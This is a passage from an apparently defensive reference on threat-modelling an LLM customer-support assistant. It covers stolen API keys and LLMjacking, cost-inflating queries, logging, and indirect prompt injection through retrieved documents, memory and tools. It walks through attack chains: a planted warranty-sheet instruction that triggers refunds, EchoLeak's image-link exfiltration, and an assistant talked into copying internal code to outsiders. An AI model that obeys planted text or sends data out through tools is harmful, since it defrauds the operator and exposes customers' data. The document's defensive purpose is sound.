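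Quotas limit use, and routing sends each request to a suitable server or model. Companies that use several models often route requests through a second gateway, which tends to hold the keys to all the models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in one such gateway, LiteLLM, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. STRIDE classes this as elevation of privilege, and ATT&CK as Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. The retailer would respond by patching the gateway promptly and keeping its administrative functions off the public network.

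### Spoofing with a stolen key

Multi-factor authentication would have hindered the thief who altered the warranty sheet, because staff can confirm a password login on a phone. A program that calls a model unattended can't confirm its login this way, so anyone who copies its API key can pass as the key's owner.

Many keys leak through carelessness. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* reports that in 2025 Truffle Security found about 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. One key appeared 57,029 times. Attackers also steal keys in bulk. ETN's *Tekoäly varasti 50 000 digitaalista avainta*, a Finnish report on research by the security company CloudSEK, describes a campaign between 9 and 19 November 2026 that took more than 50,000 credentials, including nearly 3,000 keys to AI services, from over 19,000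 servers. The attackers used AI to sort the credentials by value and ran further attacks on their victims' accounts. They got in through a software flaw that had been public since December 2025.

A key can also become dangerous after its owner publishes it in good faith. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a member of a Brazilian family describes a $14,000 bill at their small tyre shop. The shop's web page contained a Google Maps key, which Google's documentation had long treated as safe to publish. The key began to work for Gemini, Google's language model, once someone enabled that service on the project. The post gives one side of a billing dispute, but restricting every key to the services it was made for is an easy remedy whoever was at fault.

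Thieves use stolen access themselves or resell it, a practice known since 2024 as LLMjacking. The best-documented case comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident response firm, Mandiant. According to Help Net Security's account, someone supplying a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night's subscribers pay about $60 a month for what would legitimately cost $100 to $250, and Google's researchers infer from the gap that the service needs stolen keys to make a profit.

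They also saw stolen keys being supplied to this service, so the inference is sound here. A low price alone would be weaker evidence. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that charges 5 to 15% of the official price and says it does so by pooling accounts opened for their free introductory credit.

The theft maps to three ATT&CK techniques. The attacker finds the key (Unsecured Credentials, T1552), uses it (Valid Accounts, T1078) and runs models at the victim's expense (Cloud Service Hijacking, T1496.004, a sub-technique of Resource Hijacking). In the threat model, the theft belongs under spoofing, because spoofing made it possible.

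The retailer runs a downloaded model and has no account with a model provider, but if it rents its machines from a cloud company, a thief with its cloud credentials can buy model access there. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruder turned on AI services that had been switched off. Attackers can also bypass the gateway if a model server is directly reachable from the internet. Techzine's *Eerste grootschalige LLMjacking genereert tienduizenden aanvallen*, a Dutch report, says that decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. The campaign's targets included model servers without passwords and working chatbots without authentication or rate limits. Attempts began within hours of a system appearing in search engines that index internet-connected machines.

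MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) says that preventive controls cannot easily stop Cloud Service Hijacking, because it abuses features that are working as intended. That is true of the last step of the path, but the first two are easier to prevent. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived ones and accepting calls only from the company's own network. A key that expires within an hour is of little use to a reseller with monthly subscribers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes its own version of the technique, also titled *Resource Hijacking*, with sample policies that restrict which models an identity may call. The retailer uses none of these models, so it could block them all.

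Prevention will sometimes fail, so the retailer also needs alerts. AWS advises watching for newly enabled services and raised quotas. These are better warnings than heavy use, because the retailer is already losing money by the time heavy use begins. One group in Google's report tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger its victims' alerts.

### Denial of service by expensive questions

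An attacker usually has to send a lot of traffic to overwhelm an ordinary website. A language model does far more work per request, and the person sending the request can influence how much. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) lists requests sent to waste a model's computing power or deny it to others. The matching ATT&CK technique is Endpoint Denial of Service, but ATLAS has a closer match in Cost Harvesting, which covers attacks meant to run up the bill.

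Providers charge for every token in the prompt and in the model's output. A token here is a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and is unrelated to a session token. A customer may type only 30 tokens, but the retailer also pays for the rest of the prompt, and pays for the whole prompt again, now longer, after each tool call.

Suppose the retailer's model is GLM, an open-weights model that is also available as a paid service. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) gives GLM's official price in October 2026 as $1.12 per million input tokens. The retailer pays for machines instead of tokens, but the official price is a reasonable estimate of its costs.

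A customer asking for a refund causes two runs of about 4,000 tokens each. The total of 8,000 tokens costs $0.00896, or a little under one cent. Another customer, in a message of the same length, asks the assistant to compare the warranties of every kettle on sale. If the orchestrator lets the model request one search after another, it might run ten times, with each prompt 8,000 tokens longer than the one before:

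```
Tokens = 4,000 + 12,000 + 20,000 + ... + 76,000
       = 400,000
Cost   = 400,000 × $1.12 / 1,000,000
       = $0.448
```

The comparison costs fifty times as much as the refund. Both figures exclude the cost of the model's output, which would raise them, and any savings from caching repeated text, which would lower them.

Now suppose an attacker opens 100 accounts and uses them for a full day, as fast as the limits allow.

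| Limit | Loss if every message asks for a refund | Loss if every message asks for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60 requests an hour per account | $1,290 | $64,512 |
| 100,000 tokens an hour per account | At most $269 | At most $269 |
| $200 a day for the whole assistant | At most $200 | At most $200 |

Under the request limit, the loss depends on what the attacker asks, but the token limit caps it regardless. The token limit still allows a customer twelve refund requests an hour, which is plenty, and it stops the kettle comparison after the fifth run. The gateway cannot enforce this limit alone, because it can count only the 30 tokens in the arriving message and cannot predict that the message would trigger ten runs. The orchestrator has to check the remaining allowance before every run and set a maximum length for the answer.

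Real bills vary even more than the example. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another user of Google's forum describes a stolen key that made over a billion requests in about a month. Rate limits refused 99% of them, but the bill still came to $6,909. Each successful request cost less than a tenth of a cent, whereas the thief supplying Jet Night ran up nearly $2 a call, so no single limit on requests could have suited both cases.

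Even with a token limit on each account, an attacker with 10,000 accounts could cost the retailer $26,880 a day. This is a realistic worry, as TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of an intruder who got past rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts, which Google calls "burn and rotate".

Only the cap on total spending works regardless of the number of accounts, but once the attacker has used up the $200, the assistant stops for everyone. The cap therefore prevents one form of denial of service but allows another. The retailer could limit the disruption by reserving part of the budget for accounts with a purchase history and sending everyone else to its staff. It would probably still prefer a day without the assistant to an unlimited bill.

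An alert based on the cloud company's billing data is a poor substitute for a cap because the charges can appear too late. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* reports that the tyre shop's charges took ten hours to appear, while the thief in the Jet Night case needed less than eight hours for the whole $1 million. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports that three developers in Mexico, whose usual bill was about $180 a month, incurred $82,314 in charges over two days in February 2026. The retailer should therefore count tokens as the model server processes them and alert both the security and finance teams to any sudden rise, as Morin (2026) advises in *LLMjacking*.

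Unit 42 reports that attackers with privileged developer accounts remove billing limits and disable usage alerts, so the accounts that run the assistant should not have permission to change either.

### Repudiation and the evidence in the log

Suppose the assistant refunds £300 for a coffee machine, and the customer later says she never asked for it. The retailer can settle the dispute only if someone can reconstruct the whole exchange from its log.

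| What the log must hold | Why the retailer needs it |
|---|---|
| Account, session and network address, as the gateway verified them | A name typed in the chat proves nothing |
| Full prompt and the model's output | They show what the model had before it and what it asked for |
| Retrieved passages, with the version of each document | Someone may have altered the document, or restored it since |
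| Model version and settings | An update can change how the model responds to the same prompt |
| Tool calls and their results | The model may request one amount and the tool service pay another |
| Approvals, with what the approver saw | A member of staff may have approved a misleading summary |

A request number shared by every component links these entries. The log needs to include the output because models commonly generate text partly at random, so running the same prompt again may not reproduce it. The document version is just as important. If the thief who changed the kettle warranty later changed it back, a log with only the file's name would make it look as if the assistant had invented the terms.

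Even a complete log identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. Help Net Security describes a hacking tool whose buyers paste in stolen keys and point it at a list of targets. The attacks appear in the model provider's records under the key owner's name. The network address and time of day may be the owner's best evidence of innocence, so logs should include them even when the login looks normal.

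The retailer should also avoid relying only on the orchestrator's log, because an attacker who controls the orchestrator can make it write false entries. If the refund tool service keeps its own record of every request it receives, the false entries won't match that record, and an investigator will at least know that something is wrong. Tool permissions should determine which requests the service accepts from the orchestrator.

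### The log as a store of secrets

The log is worth stealing for the same reasons that it is good evidence. When customers explain why they want a refund, they write about illnesses, divorces and debts, and some paste in passwords or card numbers. The log collects all of this in one place, often in plain text.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz reported it, but Wiz thought others had probably found it too because it was so easy to find.

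The exposure involved no attack on a language model, and an ordinary password would have prevented it. It was serious because the logs contained chats and keys. The database also accepted commands from anyone, which gave visitors full control over its contents. The exposure therefore covered all four threats that STRIDE per element assigns to a log store: disclosure, tampering, denial of service and repudiation. The keys added a fifth, spoofing, since a thief could have tried them on other systems. In ATT&CK, reading the chats falls under Data from Information Repositories, and finding the keys falls under Unsecured Credentials.

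However, data-protection law in Britain and the European Union requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Deleting names and messages from the log would satisfy the privacy officer, but the retailer would then be unable to answer the customer with the coffee machine.

A sensible compromise is to split the log in two. One part records the account number, time, model version, tool call and amount, and the retailer keeps it for years. The other holds the full text, encrypted, and the retailer deletes it once the period for disputing a refund has passed. Reading the full text requires a second person's approval, and each access is logged. The long-lived part can also include a hash of each prompt, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. The retailer can use the hash to check that a surviving copy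 is genuine, but not to recover deleted text. If a fraud comes to light after the text is deleted, the retailer will still have a record of the amount it paid but may never learn why it paid it.

The orchestrator should strip API keys and passwords from each log entry before writing it, because nobody needs them to settle a dispute. Automatic filters miss some, so any key that turns up in the log should be replaced at once.

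### Attackers who switch the log off

An intruder with enough permissions can also tamper with the logs. Unit 42 lists disabling logs among the uses thieves make of stolen developer accounts. The closest technique in the Defense Impairment tactic for a cloud-hosted backend is Disable or Modify Cloud Log (T1685.002), and MITRE has separate entries for clearing system logs on Windows, Linux and Mac machines. The same tactic covers changes to service quotas, under Modify Cloud Compute Configurations (T1578.005), so a thief who raises the retailer's limits and turns off its logging has used two techniques from one tactic. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how users of its monitoring software can find and correct alert rules still filed under the retired tactic, Defense Evasion.

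The most useful control is a second copy of the log in a separate account, where the assistant's components can add entries but cannot change or delete them. An administrator of the main system would then need a second set of credentials to destroy the evidence. It also helps to store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain of hashes at that point.

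Neither measure detects an exchange that was never logged. To catch that, the retailer can have a test account send the assistant a harmless question every few minutes, and raise an alarm if the exchange doesn't appear in the second copy. Each test costs about a cent.

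## Prompts, retrieved documents and memory

The gateway can tell which account sent a message, but nobody can tell who wrote each sentence in a prompt, because the orchestrator joins text by several authors into one sequence of tokens before the model runs.

Suppose the retailer adds a memory feature. After each conversation the assistant saves short notes about the customer, and the orchestrator puts them in later prompts. The new data store and its flow add six cells to the 67 in the STRIDE table. The first prompt for the kettle complaint might then consist of these parts:

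| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | 1,500 | The retailer |
| Saved notes | 70 | The model, from the customer's earlier messages |
| Today's message | 30 | The customer |
| Passages from the warranty sheet | 2,400 | The manufacturer |

The retailer wrote well under half of its assistant's prompt. The model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so the manufacturer's paragraphs enter the same calculation as the retailer's instructions. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in the sequence marks one span as the developer's instructions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the lack of a reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

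Such marks do exist, but they aren't reliable. Many chat models have reserved tokens that open the operator's part of the prompt, the user's part or a tool result, and a careful orchestrator prevents outsiders from forging them. The model learns in training to give the operator's part more weight. It usually does so, but sometimes fails, and no code enforces it.

A trust boundary between two components works because a program there can refuse what arrives. For example, the gateway rejects any request without a valid session token, whatever else the request contains. No program does this between two paragraphs of a prompt. Marking flow 4 as a boundary reminds the team to distrust all of the model's output, but it doesn't show them whose words produced it.

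### Why a prompt has no parameterised query

Databases once had a similar problem. Many databases take queries in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever the user typed. If a customer's surname is O'Brien, the apostrophe can end the quoted name early, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. In an attack called SQL injection, someone deliberately enters text that forms a working command.

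Parameterised queries solve this. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the structure of the command from that. The program sends the surname separately, and the database treats it only as a value to compare with other surnames. This works for any surname, including ones no security engineer has anticipated.

A language model does not fix the structure of a command before the data arrives. The orchestrator may use placeholders in its template, but it fills them in before the model runs, so the model receives the equivalent of a query with the data already pasted in.

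A stricter format would not solve the problem either, because documents contain instructions that the assistant should use. If a warranty sheet requires customers to photograph the damage before returning a kettle, the assistant should ask for the photograph. A planted sentence about approving refunds could have the same grammatical form. The two differ in whether the retailer would want the model to act on them, and a parser cannot determine that from the text.

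Developers can still make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Microsoft (2025) combines carefully written standing instructions with Spotlighting, a set of methods for setting untrusted text apart, for instance by adding a special character between its words. This marks the text's origin throughout, but the model may still follow an instruction in it. OWASP advises developers to assume that injected text will eventually get past the model, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Ordinary code can enforce such restrictions with certainty, whereas a prompt can't guarantee that the model will comply.

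### Choosing a STRIDE category

Indirect prompt injection fits best under tampering, because an outsider's text changes what the prompt leads the model to do, which violates the prompt's integrity. The warranty sheet may be exactly as its author wrote it, and the author may have had every right to supply it. In the stolen-password attack, by contrast, a thief altered a stored document. Indirect prompt injection belongs in the orchestrator's tampering cell of the STRIDE table, since the orchestrator builds the prompt, and encrypting flow 4 would not help against it.

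Another analyst could reasonably choose spoofing, because a supplier's sentence is mistaken for the retailer's. A third could choose elevation of privilege, because a supplier whose role was to provide facts about kettles ends up directing the assistant. The three analysts classify the same event differently because STRIDE assumes that data and commands are clearly separated, which they aren't in a prompt.

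The choice matters less than how the application uses the model. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a database entry on this type of weakness, notes that the effects on integrity and access control depend on that use. The retailer should therefore choose its controls based on those effects.

| Consequence of the injected text | STRIDE threat | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes false warranty terms | Tampering | Nightly comparison with the manufacturer's copy |
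| An answer sends a customer's order history to an outsider | Information disclosure | A chat window that contacts no outside addresses |
| The model requests a refund that nobody is owed | Elevation of privilege | Limits that the refund tool service enforces |
| The model searches again and again | Denial of service | A token allowance that the orchestrator checks before every run |

None of these controls depends on detecting an injection. They would limit the harm equally well if the model had made a mistake, which is useful because an investigator often can't tell at first which of the two happened.

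### The entries in ATLAS and ATT&CK

ATLAS calls the basic technique LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). Besides indirect injection, MITRE describes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, and triggered injection, in which a user's action or a system event activates the planted text. The indirect form (AML.T0051.001) matters most for the support assistant. ATLAS also has entries for the steps around it, and these entries use "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation) where this reference uses "retrieval".

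| Step | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| Learn which documents the assistant searches | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) |
| Write text that the search is likely to select | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) |
| Get the text into the index | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
| Make part of one document pass for a separate document | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) |
| Have the model follow the text | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
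| Keep the text in a long conversation | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (AML.T0080.001) |
| Keep the text in saved notes | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) |

PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists LLM Prompt Injection with the maturity label Realized. MITRE labels the poisoning and crafting techniques Demonstrated. So attackers have used prompt injection, but the evidence for lasting changes to an index or a memory comes mainly from demonstrations.

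ATT&CK's two prompt injection entries, T1698 for indirect injection and T1699 for direct, are new in version 20. An earlier release mentioned prompt injection in passing in its entry on text hidden with invisible Unicode characters, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces. Version 20 also added the removal of data by AI agents, according to the Japanese report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

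ATT&CK lists both under Execution, which fits the moment when the model follows the text. But the matrix that Rees reproduces lists neither technique under Persistence or Privilege Escalation. An analyst who records only T1698 could therefore miss a planted note that stays in the assistant's memory for months. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection is only the first step of an attack. The threat model entry should cover the later steps too.

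Detection depends on the application's own log, because an injection may cause no unusual network traffic and start no unfamiliar program. ATLAS lists AI Telemetry Logging among the mitigations for AML.T0051. The retailer already records retrieved passages and tool calls under a shared request number, so it can look for refund requests in conversations where the customer never mentioned a refund, then read the passages that the orchestrator retrieved just before each request. The CWE entry also recommends testing in advance with known injection methods adapted to the model and system.

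### Who can write to the index

The group labelled "document suppliers" on the diagram tends to grow beyond a few known companies. If the retailer indexes product reviews so that the assistant can answer questions such as whether a kettle is noisy, anyone with an account can put text into other customers' prompts. Support tickets carry the same risk. PromptRiskDB includes a June 2025 exercise in which researchers from Cato Networks, a security company, delivered an injection through Jira Service Management, a widely used ticket system.

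A document planted in the index is useful to an attacker only if the search selects it. Many indexes store each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search converts the customer's question into an embedding too and returns the few passages whose embeddings are closest. An attacker who can guess a common question can write a passage that closely resembles it. MITRE notes that such content can be written to always surface for a particular query.

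The retailer can keep reviews in a separate index, search it only for questions about other buyers' opinions, and keep it out of any conversation that might lead to a refund. It should also have someone approve new sources. The approver has to see the plain text the model will receive, because attackers can hide instructions in tiny letters, in text the same colour as the page, or in a file's metadata.

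Approval is less effective against a false entry inside a genuine document. The attacker formats part of a long product manual to resemble a separate search result, perhaps with a false title, author and date. MITRE notes that nobody can delete this entry directly, since the index has no record of it. The retailer would have to find the manual that contains it, then correct or remove the manual. The orchestrator can make this forgery harder by adding titles and authors from its own records and stripping any text that imitates its separators.

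### Whose access rights apply

So far the index holds only documents that any customer may read. Suppose staff start using the same assistant, and someone adds the fraud team's guidelines, which give the refund amount below which nobody inspects returned goods. The orchestrator searches the index with its own account, which can read everything, so a customer who asks about refund limits may receive the guidelines.

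ATLAS describes this under Data from AI Services (AML.T0085), noting that AI agents may have access to data that users cannot reach directly. Another technique, RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082), concerns passwords and keys in internal documents that a company has indexed by accident. Neither attack needs an injection, because the attacker can ask for the information directly.

The search should apply the customer's own access rights before it selects any passages, so that the guidelines never enter the prompt. If the orchestrator removes forbidden passages only after the search, they may have crowded out useful ones. An instruction to keep the guidelines secret would be a weak remedy. SC Media reports OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover anything in the hidden part of a prompt, and not to rely on it alone for decisions about access.

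An index's copy of permissions can also go out of date. An index often copies a document's permissions along with its text, so an employee who leaves the fraud team may keep access to the guidelines through the assistant until the next copy. The index should check current permissions at each search, or at least update its copy as soon as they change.

Leakage between tenants is a larger risk if the retailer buys its assistant from a company that serves many retailers from one index. A missing filter could put one retailer's supplier prices into another's prompts. According to SC Media, OWASP warns that attackers may infer information about other customers' documents even when authentication works. They might, for example, notice that search scores or response times change when a similar document exists. The embeddings need protection too, because researchers have reconstructed short texts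 from them. A separate index for each tenant costs more to run but removes most of these problems and makes a forgotten filter far less damaging.

### Poisoned notes in memory

An injection in a warranty sheet normally ends with the conversation, but memory can make it last. For example, the planted text might lead the model to save a note that the customer has a lifetime guarantee. Even if the retailer restores the original sheet a week later, the note remains in the memory store. The orchestrator adds it to every future prompt for that customer, where it looks like information from the customer.

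MITRE describes how this can happen in products where the model updates its memory during ordinary conversation. Any text that influences the conversation can then influence the memory. Long conversations carry a similar risk without a memory feature, because the orchestrator includes earlier messages in each prompt. In a shared channel, one person's message can affect the answers everyone else receives.

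The most effective restriction is to let the model fill in only a few fixed fields, such as preferred language and delivery instructions, and have ordinary code reject everything else. A guarantee belongs in the order database, where the orchestrator can look it up. If free-form notes are worth the risk, each one should carry an expiry date and the identifiers of all the documents in the prompt that produced it. When the retailer removes a bad document, it can then delete every note that might derive from that document. This will also delete some harmless notes, but losing them matters little.

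### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. The attack combined retrieval, private data and an outsider's text. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send company data to an outsider without the recipient clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* analyses the attack as a chain of bypasses. In general terms, the attack had five stages.

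| Stage | What happens | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | An outsider emails an employee text that contains instructions for a model | From the internet to the company's mailbox |
| Screening | Microsoft's injection classifier fails to catch the text | From suspect content to accepted content |
| Retrieval | The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search adds the email to the prompt | From the mailbox to the prompt |
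| Scope violation | The model follows the email and selects sensitive data from its context | From the outsider's permissions to the employee's |
| Exit | The answer includes an outside address containing the data, which gets past the removal of links | From the company to the attacker's server |

The attacker could not control the employee's question, so the email had to match as many likely questions as possible. According to an account at techwormom.pages.dev, Aim Labs did this with either one long email that the index split into passages or several emails on different subjects. The last stage needed no click because a program that displays an answer may load an image automatically. The image's address contains the stolen data, so requesting the image sends the data to the attacker. ATLAS lists this technique as LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077).

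Checking the employee's access rights would not have stopped the attack, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the stolen data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an email with few privileges should not be able to relate to privileged data. Aim Labs named this problem "LLM Scope Violation". Ordinary permissions control which documents a person can open but not whether one document can influence what a model does with another.

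Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection" that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. This description gives both the cause and the consequence, which avoids an argument over the STRIDE category. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 on the CVSS scale. A serious loss of confidentiality alone, confined to one component, would score 7.5, so Microsoft probably counted damage beyond the component under attack.

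Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft issued an advisory the same day that rated the vulnerability critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

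The fix closed this chain, but Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, counts about a dozen earlier products with similar flaws. Willison calls the underlying condition the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out.

The support assistant has all three if its chat window loads images from any address. The assistant needs the order history and the warranty sheets, so the retailer should remove the route for sending data out. The chat window can show plain text, with images and links only from the retailer's own site. The chat window's code has to enforce this restriction, because an instruction to the model not to produce outside links could fail like any other instruction.

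### How often injections succeed

Published incidents are a poor basis for estimating how common prompt injection is. Polygraf AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks*, a security vendor's guide, says prompt injection was the route of attack in most real AI incidents at companies. OWASP ranks it first among LLM risks, but acknowledges that it would miss the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. OWASP's view is that few clean cases become public because companies defend hard against injection. That may be right, but attackers may also have found stolen keys easier to use, and victims may not recognise an injection when it happens.

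Controlled tests are more informative. Polygraf AI gives results for an agent that operates a graphical interface, without safeguards. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% across 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

```
P = 1 − (1 − 0.178)^n

n = 8:    P = 79%
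n = 200:  P = more than 99.99%
```

If every attempt had the same chance of success, eight should have been enough to reach the level that the test reached after 200. The most likely explanation is that some attacks succeeded quickly while others failed almost every time. An average rate is therefore a poor forecast for any one system. An agent that clicks through web pages also differs greatly from an assistant that reads warranty sheets, and a newer model or added safeguards would change the result too.

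The retailer needs to run its own test, with its own model, documents and tools. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time and uses adaptive attacks. If a team changes its model and its standing instructions together, it can't tell which change helped. The attacks should adapt because a real attacker who fails will try something else.

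An injection success rate too low to show up in testing can still matter when a system has many customers. If a tester plants text in a copy of the index and runs 1,000 conversations without one success, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, if 2,000 customers a day ask questions that retrieve a poisoned document, up to six injections a day could succeed, and the attacker would need to write only that one document.

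## Tools and the permissions behind them

The damage from six successful injections a day depends on what the model's output can trigger. In the support assistant, the worst action it can trigger is a payment, which goes through only if several pieces of ordinary code work together.

For each tool, the prompt contains a name, a short description and the fields that a request must fill in. The refund tool might require an order number, an amount and a reason. When the model outputs text in the agreed format, the orchestrator checks that the tool exists and that each field holds the right type of value. It then sends the request along flow 5 with its own credential, since the model has none. The tool service checks that credential, then uses a credential of its own to call the payment system.

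It is worth keeping both credentials out of the prompt because attackers use agents to search connected tools for passwords and keys. Zenity, a security company, describes this as AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098 in ATLAS). The format checks catch only mistakes such as a missing order number. They can't verify that anybody wanted the refund, so whether the payment goes through depends on what the orchestrator's credential permits.

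### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system directory, where it saved usage statistics. A user asked it to write debugging output to the billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission to write there but not the user's.

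The easiest way to build the support assistant repeats this mistake by giving the orchestrator one service account that can refund any order and using it for every customer. The tool service recognises the orchestrator and issues the refund. Suppliers and product reviewers have no right to issue refunds, but if either writes text that the model follows, the resulting request carries the service account's full permissions. Any injection that reaches a tool call is therefore elevation of privilege as well as tampering.

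AI Agent Tool Invocation is technique AML.T0053 in ATLAS. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists it under Execution and Privilege Escalation and labels its maturity Demonstrated.

The team can judge how serious the elevation is by comparing the account's permissions with those of whoever wrote the text. If the account could only look up delivery dates, a supplier who hijacked it would gain little.

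### From a warranty sheet to a refund

Written as a sentence, the threat is:

Someone who can edit a kettle manufacturer's documents adds an instruction to a warranty sheet, so that the assistant refunds kettles that nobody has returned or complained about.

The refund goes to the card that paid for the kettle, so the attacker needs accomplices who buy kettles, ask the assistant a harmless question about descaling, and keep both the kettle and the refund.

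| Step | Component | STRIDE | Technique | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The altered sheet enters the index | Document index | T | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | A new document version, with the supplier's account and the upload time |
| The search selects the planted passage for the prompt | Orchestrator | T | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | The passage and its version, in the log of the exchange |
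| The model follows it and outputs a refund request | Model server | T | Indirect Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001; ATT&CK T1698) | A refund request that nothing in the customer's messages explains |
| The orchestrator sends the request under its own account | Orchestrator | E | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | The tool call, under the same request number |
| The service pays | Refund tool service | None of its own; follows from E | Financial Theft (ATT&CK T1657) | A payment with no return or fault report to match it |

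If the assistant fetched warranty sheets through a tool instead of an index, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) would be a better match for the first row. Zenity describes this technique as planting content where an agent will later pick it up.

Most of this evidence looks ordinary on its own, because suppliers routinely update their sheets, searches return them, and customers get refunds. The request number links the last four rows, and the document version links them to the first. Searching for refunds that customers never mentioned will find careless accomplices, but a careful one will complain about a crack that does not exist. The retailer can catch careful accomplices by comparing refund rates between versions of a document. If 2% of conversations about a kettle ended in a refund under the old sheet and 30% do under the new one, the retailer should have someone read the new sheet.

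### Data that leaves through a permitted tool

Copying an order history is harder to detect than stealing money, because the records stay in place and the accounts still balance. For example, the retailer might add a tool that reports faults to manufacturers and has a free-text field for the details. Text planted in a warranty sheet could lead the model to fill that field with the customer's address and past orders. The tool would work as designed and send the report to an approved recipient.

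MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) covers this case. Any tool that can write something can carry data out, because the agent can put sensitive information in the tool's input fields. MITRE's examples include emails, documents, customer records and generated images. PromptRiskDB labels the technique Realized, a stronger label than it gives tool invocation in general. It also describes a June 2025 exercise in which Zenity researchers used prompt injection to extract an organisation's data through an AI customer-service agent, a system much like the retailer's. An attacker's first task is to find out which tools an agent has. PromptRiskDB lists no mitigation for that step, so the retailer should assume that attackers know its agent's tools.

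三村 reports that version 20 of ATT&CK added a counterpart, a technique for data removal by AI agents. An older entry, MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) (T1567), covers attackers who send data out through services that the victim's network already permits. Its examples include a campaign that took data from Salesforce through the product's own interfaces.

The advice in that entry only partly suits an assistant. Several of its analytics flag programs that suddenly start using the network, but a tool service uses the network all day. The analytic that flags an unusual number of uploads from an account is more useful. MITRE also recommends a web proxy that blocks unauthorised services, but that would not prevent misuse of an authorised one.

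Mandiant's testers got a company's internal AI assistant to leak sensitive code, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). They persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant copied the company's internal code to the testers' account. A rule that allowed only the company's own GitHub account would have blocked the transfer.

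The retailer can also plant a canary, a fake customer record with an order number that no genuine request would contain. If the number appears in a tool call, data is leaking. Schneier and colleagues rate canaries as cheap to deploy and maintain, with no effect on users, but the alarm comes only after something has read the record. The alarm is not triggered if the attacker takes other customers' data but not the fake record.

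### Tools from other companies

Companies often connect their assistants to third-party tools, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server sends the orchestrator a list of the tools it offers, with a plain-language description of each. The orchestrator copies these descriptions into the prompt so that the model can choose among the tools.

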